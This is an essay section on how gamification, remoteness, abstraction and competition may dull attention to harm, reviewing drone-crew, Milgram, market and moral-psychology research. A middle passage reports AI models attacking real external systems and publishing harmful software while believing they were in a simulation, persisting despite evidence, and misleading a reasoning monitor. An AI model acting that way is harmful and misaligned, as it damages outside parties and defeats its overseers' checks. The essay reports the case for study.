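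The argument starts from the claim that points and rankings shift attention from the purpose of a task to the reward. If this lasts, workers act for the reward instead of on their own values. The moral worth of an action depends partly on the reason for it, so work can have the right outcome and still be "defective in moral quality". Immanuel Kant made a similar point about a shopkeeper who charges honest prices only because honesty is good for business. Kim adds that if metrics replace reasons throughout a workplace, its members may lose the shared language they use to discuss what their work is for.

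*Ethical issues in gamification*, an earlier survey, discusses exploitation, manipulation, harms and effects on character as separate problems. Kim's objection could therefore still apply to a scheme that exploits and deceives nobody.

Kim's article is a philosophical argument, although the words "study finds" in the title of Miller's summary suggest a measurement. Testing its opening claim about attention would take experiments, and its cases only illustrate the claim. In one case, staff at Omnicare's pharmaceutical help desk earned badges through a system called OmniQuest, and an employee said, "I cannot wait to see what my badges are." This shows that the employee enjoyed the badges, but not that the employee thought less about the patients waiting for medicine. People can want both to earn a badge and to help, and the badge might even keep a bored employee alert at night.

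There is better evidence that rankings change what people aim for. *Gamification of task performance with leaderboards* found that a leaderboard raised performance about as much as difficult or impossible goals did. The researchers concluded that participants had set themselves goals near the top of the leaderboard without anyone asking them to. Effort put into climbing a ranking isn't available for other things, but the experiment didn't measure whether participants paid less attention to anything else.

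Playing for points can also lead to more cheating than playing for money. In *Beyond monetary value*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which 116 students saw faces for 20 milliseconds, said whether each was male or female, and then marked their own answers. The task was almost impossible, so students who reached the target had almost certainly cheated. Among those playing for points, 76.7% cheated, compared with 55.4% of those playing for money. Those who cheated for points also started earlier and cheated more often. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 38 percentage points.

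Chen and colleagues think people find it easier to justify claiming extra points than extra money. If so, points would make the excuses Bandura described easier to find. But students who cheated for money gained at the researchers' expense, while the points were worth nothing, so students who cheated for points may have judged, correctly, that they weren't hurting anyone. The experiment also had no group without rewards, so it can't show that adding points makes people less honest.

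Neither experiment involved a victim whom participants could overlook. To test Kim's claim directly, researchers could give a group of engineers the same task, with a randomly chosen half earning points for it, and then ask all of them, without mentioning ethics, what they would want to settle before releasing the product.

### Drone crews and the "PlayStation mentality"

Kim's other main case is military drone crews, some of whose former members have compared their missions to video games. The phrase "PlayStation mentality" goes back at least to 2010. *Drone Personnel* (2017) recounts a 2010 warning by the United Nations special rapporteur Philip Alston that operators thousands of miles from the battlefield might develop such an attitude to killing. A campaign group's report, also from 2010, went further and described drone personnel as seeing "mere blips on screens" instead of human beings.

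Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones, interviewed 111 crew members who had killed people with them. None thought the work was like playing a video game, and 85% thought any comparison was invalid. Several pointed out that a game has a reset button. They averaged 2.4 hours of gaming a week, which isn't unusually high, and the groups that played most objected most strongly to the comparison.

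Another part of the interviews came closer to an unprompted measure of attention to harm than the question about video games, which invites people to defend their profession. Campo asked crew members whether they had ever come close to using their weapons but not done so. Twenty-two described missions in which somebody had directed them to strike, something "did not feel right", and they looked into it and recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 believed that obeying at once would almost certainly have caused unintended casualties. Nobody checked their accounts, but they describe people who noticed a possible harm while looking at a screen.

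The interviews don't fully rule out this worry. Fourteen people, or 16.3% of those who seem to have answered the question, said they sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from combat. Thirteen of them still reported an emotional, social or cognitive reaction to their first kill. One crew member wanted to feel disconnected because "it helps me prevent the remorse", which sounds more like moral disengagement than failure to notice harm. The interviewer was an officer from the same community, so crew members may have been reluctant to admit to him that they had ever treated killing lightly.

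Some crew members' answers suggest that attention depends on how close the harm is. One said that gathering intelligence was "like a video game", but that "a mental switch happens instantly" when the crew prepares to strike. Another had to make a conscious effort to remember that the work was real. Most AI research is more like the long hours of watching than the minutes before a strike, because researchers seldom get a signal that their work is about to hurt somebody. The crews' reassuring answers about killing may therefore not apply well to AI labs.

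Research in other countries also contradicts the view of drone crews as detached gamers. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, rejects the idea that they are indifferent to killing. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (2025), Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers interviewed 11 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel. They warn that assuming drone pilots suffer less than other personnel could add to the stigma around the pilots' problems.

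Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between drone crews who had tracked a target for a long time and those who hadn't, and sharper video made no difference either. These findings weaken a common and plausible explanation for the crews' reactions, that they see more of their victims than other pilots do. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone crews' mental health, describes operators watching a target's daily routine and family before a strike and then seeing the aftermath in high definition. In any case, guilt after a strike is weak evidence about how much attention crews paid to harm before it.

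An experiment gives the critics of drones more support. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) had students operate a machine that the students believed was crushing ladybirds. Each student was randomly assigned either to be beside the machine or to watch it by video from another room. On a nine-point scale of negative feeling, the students in the other room averaged 5.06 and those beside the machine 5.91 (d = 0.42). The remote group also chose to kill slightly more insects, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with the same machine had found significantly more killing at a distance but no significant difference in feelings.

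Distance seems to have weakened students' feelings about a harm they knew about. The machine awarded no points, and distance did not significantly change how real the task felt to them, though it should have if a screen turned killing into a game.

Ukraine has since introduced real points for drone units. *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* (Mills) explains that a unit earns 12 points for killing a Russian soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and up to 50 for a mobile rocket system. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment. *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare* (Shuster, 2025) compares parts of the scheme to the video games Roblox and Fortnite. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) describes an operator browsing military equipment as if in an online shop.

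Others think the comparison with games is misleading. Murphy, a researcher in international politics at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the scheme is mainly a way to get equipment to units that need it and doesn't turn killing into play. This seems at least partly right, since a unit that runs out of drones has a serious reason to want points.

The scheme also doesn't hide the deaths. Units submit video of their strikes, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one recording in which the camera zooms in on a dead soldier's face. An operator who has to film a body to earn points will almost certainly notice it. The points might still make operators less troubled by killing, or less attentive to people who are worth no points, such as a civilian near the target. To find out, researchers would need to compare how operators treat such people when strikes earn points and when they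 don't.

### Believing it is only an exercise

A person can also ignore harm because they think none is possible. They may be right at first but go on believing it after the situation has changed, and a recent case involving AI systems shows how that might happen.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude AI models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their task was to find a hidden piece of information, and they attacked outside organisations while looking for it.

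In its first account of three of the incidents, published on 30 July, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and it now described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless.

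The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it continued to attack at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

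The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This comparison resembles a framing experiment because only the context differed. But the context included many hours of work towards a goal as well as the statement about a simulation, so the model's pursuit of that goal may have caused the bias.

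An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, though in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

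Some trust in the original statement was reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tester starts out 99% sure that a system is a simulation, and then sees three independent signs that are each five times as likely if the system is real. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to

99 : (5 × 5 × 5) = 99 : 125

The probability that the system is real is now 125/224, or about 56%. After one sign it was only about 5%, so a careful tester could dismiss one sign but not all three. A tester who explains away each sign separately, and each time returns to being 99% sure the system isn't real, will never reach 56%. If the possible damage is serious enough, even a 5% chance that the system is real is a good reason to stop and ask.

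These incidents are an analogy, not evidence about people. Language models learn very differently from human testers, and their written reasoning doesn't always match what drives their behaviour. Like the Volkswagen chief executive's talk of a technical problem, Mythos 5's statements about a simulation could reflect either a sincere mistake or an excuse. Anthropic found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

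Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. By analogy, a human reviewer who relies on a team's own description of a project as "only a prototype" could make the same mistake, particularly if the description was accurate when the team first wrote it.

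### Games in which harm is what scores

Exercises can also help people notice harm. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of one of these tests. It kept the hidden prize for the models, but the researchers now counted how often the models took seriously harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The researchers are cautious about these results because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

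Security teams use the same principle when some members play the attackers. They succeed by finding damage that a real intruder could do, so the game gives them a reason to look for it. In role-play, which Princeton's ethics course also uses, someone can speak for a person the product might hurt.

Points can work in this way too. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that Ukraine's scheme, if it stays within the law of war, can encourage drone units to comply with that law. In a master's thesis, Vrettis (2025) designed a ranking for online video games that gives players points for helping others, in response to abusive behaviour. Only 16 people tried it, too few for a convincing test, but the design shows that a ranking can reward helping others as easily as it can reward kills.

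A reward for finding dangers must be large enough to compete with the rewards for other work. Suppose engineers earn 5 points for each fault they fix and can fix four an hour, while somebody looking for dangers to the public finds one every five hours. If a danger earns b points, looking for dangers earns b/5 points an hour and fixing faults earns 20, so looking for dangers earns more only if b is more than 100. A lab that offers 20 points for reporting a danger will appear to value safety, but its engineers will still earn more points by ignoring dangers and fixing faults.

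Even a generous reward directs attention only to the harms that somebody has thought to include. Anthropic ran security exercises before releasing its models, but it had never tried one that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The incidents happened in that kind of situation, where its testers had not looked for harm.

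## Does abstraction hide the people affected?

A formal description of a technical problem can leave harms out. The error-rate formula for face recognition, for example, has to leave out the people in the photographs because it is useful only if it applies to any set of photographs. A computer scientist who uses the formula may or may not then stop thinking about those people. Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of whether people treat victims worse when the victims are far away or known only in general terms.

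### Milgram's victim, near and far

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran many versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his original data sheets. Four versions differ mainly in how close the learner was to the participant.

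| Where the learner was | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, screaming | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Hearing the learner scream made almost no difference to participants' obedience. If distance worked by keeping people from noticing harm, the screams should have reduced obedience sharply, unless participants had already assumed the learner was in pain. Obedience dropped only when the learner was in the same room, which gave participants little new information about the harm. Distance therefore seems to have changed how they responded to a harm they knew about. The groups were small, though, and the true drop between the screaming and same-room versions could plausibly be anywhere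 from about 1 to 44 percentage points.

Another version is closer to work in a modern laboratory. The participant only read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. The person giving the shocks was an actor, and seeing a colleague comply may explain part of this result. When two actors playing colleagues refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued.

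Haslam and colleagues pooled data from 740 participants in 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants obeyed less when the learner was closer and more when somebody else gave the shocks, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the versions. They warn that some participants doubted the shocks were real and that the experimenter often departed from the script. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a newer analysis of the data, which also found that participants obeyed less when the learner was closer, and that they obeyed more when the experimenter was closer.

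Milgram believed that participants concentrated so hard on following instructions that they lost sight of the consequences. Haslam, Reicher and Birney reject this explanation in *Questioning authority*. They argue that participants were visibly torn, so they had noticed the learner's suffering, and that those who continued did so because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. Their main evidence is how hesitant participants responded to the experimenter's prompts. "The experiment requires that you continue" worked best, while "You have no choice, you must continue" worked worst. In Milgram's study, the experimenter gave that order only after milder requests had failed, so only the most reluctant participants heard it, but the researchers found the same pattern in a controlled experiment of their own.

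They call this behaviour engaged followership. They think that placing the learner closer reduced obedience because participants then identified less with the scientist and more with the learner. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues add that what stood out most in participants' later reactions was how happy they were to have helped.

But by that time, Milgram had told them what the research was for. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz challenged the engaged followership explanation after analysing interviews recorded immediately after the experiment. In those interviews, obedient participants most often said they had continued because the learner wasn't really being harmed. Some may have believed this and others may have needed an excuse, but either way they weren't citing devotion to science. If engaged followership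 is even partly right, pointing out the victims to researchers who believe in their lab's mission may not be enough to change what they do.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, people think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. By the same logic, AI researchers would think only in general terms about people their work might affect years later in another country.

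Psychologists have reached opposite conclusions about how abstraction affects moral judgment. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge distant wrongdoing more harshly. They argued that, from a distance, people apply general principles and give less weight to mitigating details. For example, someone who hears about sex between siblings from a distance would think "incest" and pay less attention to the couple's use of contraception.

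*Construal levels and moral judgment* (Gong and Medin, 2012) changed how abstractly people thought without changing the distance. Gong and Medin had 34 students write about staying healthy. Half explained why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on, while the other half explained how in ever more detail. All the students then judged four acts, including cheating in an exam, on a scale where 5 meant extremely unacceptable. Those who had explained why gave an average rating of 2.5, and those who had explained how gave 3.7, so abstract thinking made judgments milder. In another of their experiments, it also made good deeds seem less good.

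Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four larger experiments to try to resolve the conflicting findings. They found no systematic effect of distance in time. Social distance made judgments more extreme, as Eyal and colleagues had found, but direct instructions to think abstractly made them milder, as Gong and Medin had found. One could therefore cite this literature to predict that AI researchers will judge distant harms either more harshly or more mildly.

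*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, casts doubt on the theory itself. In 78 laboratories, 11,775 people chose which of two descriptions better fitted each of a series of everyday actions. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined the actions taking place next year instead of tomorrow chose, on average, only 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19, an effect size (d) of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. Distance in space and low probability had no detectable effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but this result disappeared once the researchers allowed for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering.

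This finding also makes it less likely that abstract thinking explains why people lied less when Rees and colleagues had them describe a Monday two years away. But the questionnaire Calderon and colleagues used covers only the difference between why and how, so it can't show what happens when a description leaves people out altogether. The moral experiments are limited in a different way, because participants read about the wrongdoing and so did not have to notice it themselves.

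### Showing one victim

If abstraction hides people, an obvious remedy is to describe one person affected. In an experiment reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave about twice as much to charity as people who read statistics about hunger. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) tested the same idea with a somewhat different procedure and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, identifying the victim explained 0.000 of the variation in their results, and at most 0.003. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and put the average correlation at 0.002.

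A lab that shows its engineers a photograph of one wrongly arrested person shouldn't count on this effect to change what they do. But some engineers might learn from the photograph that the software can get people arrested, whereas the donors in both groups already knew that children were hungry.

### Learning to talk like a nuclear strategist

The most detailed account of how a technical language can change what its speakers think about comes from nuclear strategy. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) draws on a year Carol Cohn spent among the civilian experts who worked out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She liked many of them and wanted to know how decent people could discuss nuclear war so calmly.

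The strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and bombs with less radioactive fallout "clean". At first Cohn asked her questions in ordinary English, and they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their vocabulary they took her seriously, but she could no longer ask everything she wanted to. The language had no word for peace, and the nearest term, "strategic stability", meant a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. Anybody who said "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert. The new words were fun to use, and she found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

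Cohn came to believe that blunter words would not solve the problem, because the strategists' calculations were about weapons. One of her examples shows why. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo, and each of the attacker's missiles carries w warheads. Then

enemy missiles destroyed per missile fired = w / 2

If w is 1, an attacker who fires 1,000 missiles destroys 500 and has none left, while the other side still has the rest of its arsenal. A magazine article that Cohn quotes concluded from this sort of reasoning that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed", even though the country attacked would have suffered a thousand nuclear explosions. The formula has no variable for deaths, so it would leave them out even if strategists said "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage".

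The formula is still useful. If w is 10, each missile fired destroys five enemy missiles, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Governments that understand this can agree to build single-warhead missiles, which may save millions of lives. Cohn's more persuasive complaint is that the experts accepted no other language for discussing security, so they dismissed questions about people as somebody else's subject.

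Cohn's account describes one person's experience, and the language may not have been the only cause. The workshop where she started offered luxurious rooms, a large fee and gossip about presidents, all of which gave newcomers reasons to want to belong. But already liking such work can't easily explain the change, because Cohn arrived as a critic and was drawn in even though she was watching for this effect.

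Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, describes the same drift nearly four decades later. As a young nuclear scholar, she grew frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon and fell silent, but she later decided that their reaction was probably the more normal one. She had read Cohn as a student, so her account doesn't independently confirm Cohn's. Larkin also thinks that every field needs its own language and that people who study nuclear war probably have to keep some distance from their subject. She once saw nuclear professionals come close to a fistfight over civilian deaths in a "limited" exchange, so the language had not stopped all of them from caring. She considers it an open question whether the language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

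### Cryptography's imaginary adversary

Cryptographers call anyone who tries to break a system "the adversary", define it by what it can see and compute, and often draw it in talks as a little devil. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, objected to this in a 2015 essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*. He wrote that "whimsical adversaries engender a chimerical field", and thought that researchers who picture a red devil with a pitchfork will choose different problems from those who picture a surveillance apparatus costing $53 billion a year.

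The cartoon does no harm to the mathematics. A proof that nobody with limited computing power can break a code covers an intelligence agency as well as a devil. Rogaway's concern was which problems researchers choose and whom they cast as the adversary, and one of his examples was differential privacy. This is a way of answering questions about a database while revealing very little about any one person in it. A method M is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

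Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε sets how much protection people get. If it is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding your record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. An outsider who sees the answers therefore learns almost nothing about you. But in the usual arrangement, the database's owner holds your full record, and researchers assume the owner is trustworthy. Rogaway pointed out that the owner may be the real threat, and that the obvious protection is not to collect the data.

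His essay is an experienced insider's view of the field and does not measure what cryptographers think about. But the example shows how a precise definition of harm can direct attention to one possible wrongdoer and away from a more powerful one.

### A fair score in an unfair court

Andrew Selbst and colleagues made a related argument about machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists who want a fair system usually define fairness in terms of the data, the model and its output. Selbst and colleagues described five mistakes, or "traps", that can follow. An invented case about the kind of risk score that some courts use can illustrate all five.

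Suppose software predicts which defendants would miss their court hearing if released. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants would miss it, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The software labels 50 people in group A as high-risk and is right about 40 of them. It labels 20 people in group B as high-risk and is right about 16. Its developers call it fair if the high-risk label is correct equally often in both groups. The label is correct 80% of the time in each, so the software meets their definition.

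| Trap | The mistake | What happens in this court |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Judges jail nearly everyone with the label in group A but release half of those in group B, and the software still passes |
| Portability | Reusing a system in a setting it doesn't fit | Another county buys the software, although people there miss hearings for different reasons |
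| Formalism | Reducing a disputed idea such as fairness to a formula | Defendants have no way to challenge their label, which many would consider the most unfair thing about it |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the technology changes the people who use it | Judges stop asking defendants about their circumstances |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | Nobody considers evening hearings, which might help more than any prediction |

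This argument is conceptual, so it shows what a formal definition can leave out but not how often researchers overlook it. The researchers being criticised chose to work on fairness because they had already noticed that software could hurt people. Abstraction evidently didn't stop them from noticing harm in general, though it may have narrowed the kinds of harm they looked for.

### Modules and responsibility

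Developers build most AI systems out of modules, pieces of software that other people can reuse without knowing how they work. A module's developer doesn't need to know what others will build with it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus examined the consequences in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023) by interviewing 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on the answers. Many thought those questions were a job for whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

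Researchers who overlook the people affected by their work are sometimes doing what Bandura called displacement of responsibility, but sometimes they really don't know who is affected. A developer who writes a face-matching module may have no way to find out whether a customer uses it to sort family albums or track protesters. The customer may assume that the developer has already tested for mistaken matches. Each can have a reasonable view of their own job while nobody checks the whole system. Milgram's participants who only read out the questions were in a similar position, except that they could hear the learner.

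The interviews are better evidence of where engineers place responsibility than of what they notice, because the guidelines had already raised the subject of harm. Widder and Nafus suggest that developers start from their existing relationships instead of trying to foresee every use. The module's author could at least ask its biggest customers how they use it.

### A danger that never came to mind

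Fabio Urbina and colleagues used AI to look for new medicines. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they admitted with unusual frankness that they had not considered how somebody might misuse technology like theirs until a security conference asked them to. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. They had been vaguely aware of concerns about dangerous chemicals, but thought these did not apply to them because they worked mainly on computers. Even their earlier research on toxic substances had not made them think of misuse.

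This fits ethical fading better than moral disengagement, since they say they had no worry to excuse. They were recalling this afterward, and ignorance is easier to admit than indifference, but they volunteered it in print even though it did some harm to their reputation. It is less clear that abstraction caused this. They also wrote that they had spent decades trying to improve human health, and people who are confident that their work does good may not look for ways it could do harm. Whatever the cause, one direct question from outsiders was enough to make them see the danger.

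### Why technical work needs abstraction

Researchers need abstraction. A programmer who tried to keep every affected person in mind while fixing a sorting function would never finish, and those people need the function to work.

Formal definitions can also reveal harms that are hard to see in individual cases. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, but about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru calculated an ordinary error rate separately for each group.

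The court's software has a similar hidden problem. In group A, 50 people would have come to their hearing, and 10 of them (20%) got the high-risk label anyway. In group B it was 4 out of 80, or 5%. Let p be the share of a group who would miss the hearing, v the share of labels that are correct, and t the share of those who would miss it that the software catches. Then

share of reliable people wrongly labelled = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

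Both v and t are 0.8 in each group, so the difference comes entirely from p. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship to show that if two groups differ in p, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both can't also make both kinds of error at equal rates. The developers therefore have to decide which inequality is worse. They can't settle that with mathematics, but people who only talked about treating defendants fairly would probably not have discovered that they had to choose.

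Differential privacy can also protect people from the database's owner, if people randomize their answers before sending them. Suppose a company asks its customers whether they have used illegal drugs. Each customer secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. No answer is more than three times as likely from one person as from another, so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of customers say "yes", the company can estimate that 30% have used drugs, but it can't be sure whether any particular customer has. Survey researchers have used methods like this since the 1960s, but a designer will look for one only after considering the company a possible threat.

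## Does competition reduce moral concern?

A formal description of a project leaves people out, and describing the project as a race includes only rivals. A team that follows its rival's progress all day may have little attention left for anyone its software could hurt. Or the team may notice the harm but decide that dealing with it would let a close rival get ahead. Most experiments on competition can't separate these possibilities, because they measure conduct, such as cheating or giving to charity, and not attention.

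Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver measured whether business-intelligence professionals noticed moral issues, and they linked competitive settings with more moral awareness. This may be because these professionals had learned to expect dirty tricks. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that competitors fail to notice harm.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Studies of whether competition makes people behave worse had produced conflicting results. Each team had designed its own experiment, so nobody could tell whether the results differed because of the methods or by chance. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) collected designs from 95 teams, each for an experiment with a competitive version and a control version. The coordinators drew 50 designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123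 online participants to the experiments, about 400 to each. They published their analysis plan beforehand and reported every result, so selective reporting could not distort the average.

The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer. In the competitive version, anyone who reported a higher score than a random opponent got another 70p, and the team measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, participants moved sliders to the middle of a screen, either with no prize or in a contest where the best of 25 players won £10. They then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. A third team awarded only symbolic medals and measured how participants treated the other players afterwards. Cheating or deception was the measure in 23 experiments, and most of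 the rest measured generosity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect size (d) was −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027, which is roughly the range of average effects compatible with the data. To see how small this is, pick one competitor and one non-competitor at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the probability that the competitor behaved less morally is

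Φ(0.086 / √2) ≈ 0.52

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. If competition made no difference, the probability would be 0.50.

The effect varied a good deal from one experiment to another. After removing the variation they would expect from chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, the share of designs in which competition makes no difference or improves behaviour is

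1 − Φ(0.086 / 0.169) ≈ 0.3

By the same calculation, competition would worsen behaviour by more than 0.2 in about a quarter of designs and improve it by more than 0.2 in about one in twenty. A single experiment, even a huge one, could therefore easily give a misleading answer. Competition between AI labs is also just one kind of competition, and nobody can tell from the average where its effect falls in this range.

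Huber and colleagues tried to explain the differences by what kind of moral behaviour each team had measured, whether winners got money, and whether participants' moral behaviour affected their chances of winning. Together these features accounted for only about 6% of the variation, but 45 experiments are too few to test such explanations well.

Each team had also rated the quality of ten other designs. Competition had a clear effect in the worse-rated half of the designs but not in the better-rated half. However, a small effect is harder to detect with only half the data, and across all 45 designs, Huber and colleagues found no significant relationship between a design's rating and its result. A bigger concern is that in four experiments, participants dropped out at different rates in the competitive and control versions, so the people who finished may not have been comparable. Allowing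 for this reduced the average effect to −0.066, which is still significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one the researchers had set themselves.

Competition probably makes people behave a little worse on average, at least when they compete for small sums against strangers online. Rivalry at work could have a larger effect, since careers depend on the outcome, or a smaller one, since colleagues remember who cheated.

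A member of one of the 45 teams described a further analysis in Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*. Pairs of participants competed in a number-guessing game, then each person played a separate game that tested honesty. Competition had a small effect overall (d = −0.1), which was not statistically significant. When the team separated winners from losers, only the losers had become less honest (d = −0.34). If this is right, labs that have fallen behind deserve more scrutiny than the leaders. But the analysis was exploratory, it probably covered only about a hundred losers, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared.

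### Markets and mice

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment on this subject. They asked participants to choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus and laboratories would otherwise have killed them; the researchers bought and kept those that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the market version, a "seller" and a "buyer" bargained over how to divide €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died. 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market the price of a mouse's life fell much further, according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013).

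*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn article, reports Falk and Szech's view that trading makes harm easier to excuse because traders share the guilt. They also suggest that people in a large market can tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. AI developers make the same argument when they say that a worse lab would build the system anyway.

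Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann rejected the conclusion. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that the share of mice that died was almost the same whether people decided alone (45.9%) or bargained in pairs (47.7%). Falk and Szech had argued that far fewer mice should have died in the market, because both traders had to agree. If 45.9% of people would accept €10, the chance that two random people both would is

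0.459 × 0.459 ≈ 0.21

Breyer and Weimann replied that the two traders didn't both have to accept €10, since someone who would settle for €5 could trade with someone who wanted €15. The right figure is therefore higher than 21%, by an amount that depends on the prices people had in mind. They also argued that choosing alone at a fixed price is more like ordinary shopping than bargaining is, so Falk and Szech had called the wrong version the "market".

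A more basic problem is that the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds, so either the market or the repetition could have caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) later varied the two separately in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

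| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the table also shows that repetition made a large difference, while bargaining made hardly any when the number of rounds was the same.

Part of the reason is that the researchers used each person's lowest price in any round, so people who played ten rounds had ten chances to give in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's typical price instead, the share after ten rounds fell to about 57%, still well above 41%. In the ten-round version without bargaining, about 40% of participants named the same price every time, and they were no more selfish than people who decided once. Among the others, 42% would accept 10 francs or less in their strictest round, but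 89% would in their most lenient round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treated one good decision as permission for a worse one later.

If the same happens in AI labs, how often a team faces a decision could matter more than whether it has a rival. A team that decides before every release whether to run an expensive safety test has many chances to skip it. But the experimental results are about people who had noticed the harm. Participants knew what their choice would cause, and Falk and Szech had even shown theirs a video of mice dying from gas.

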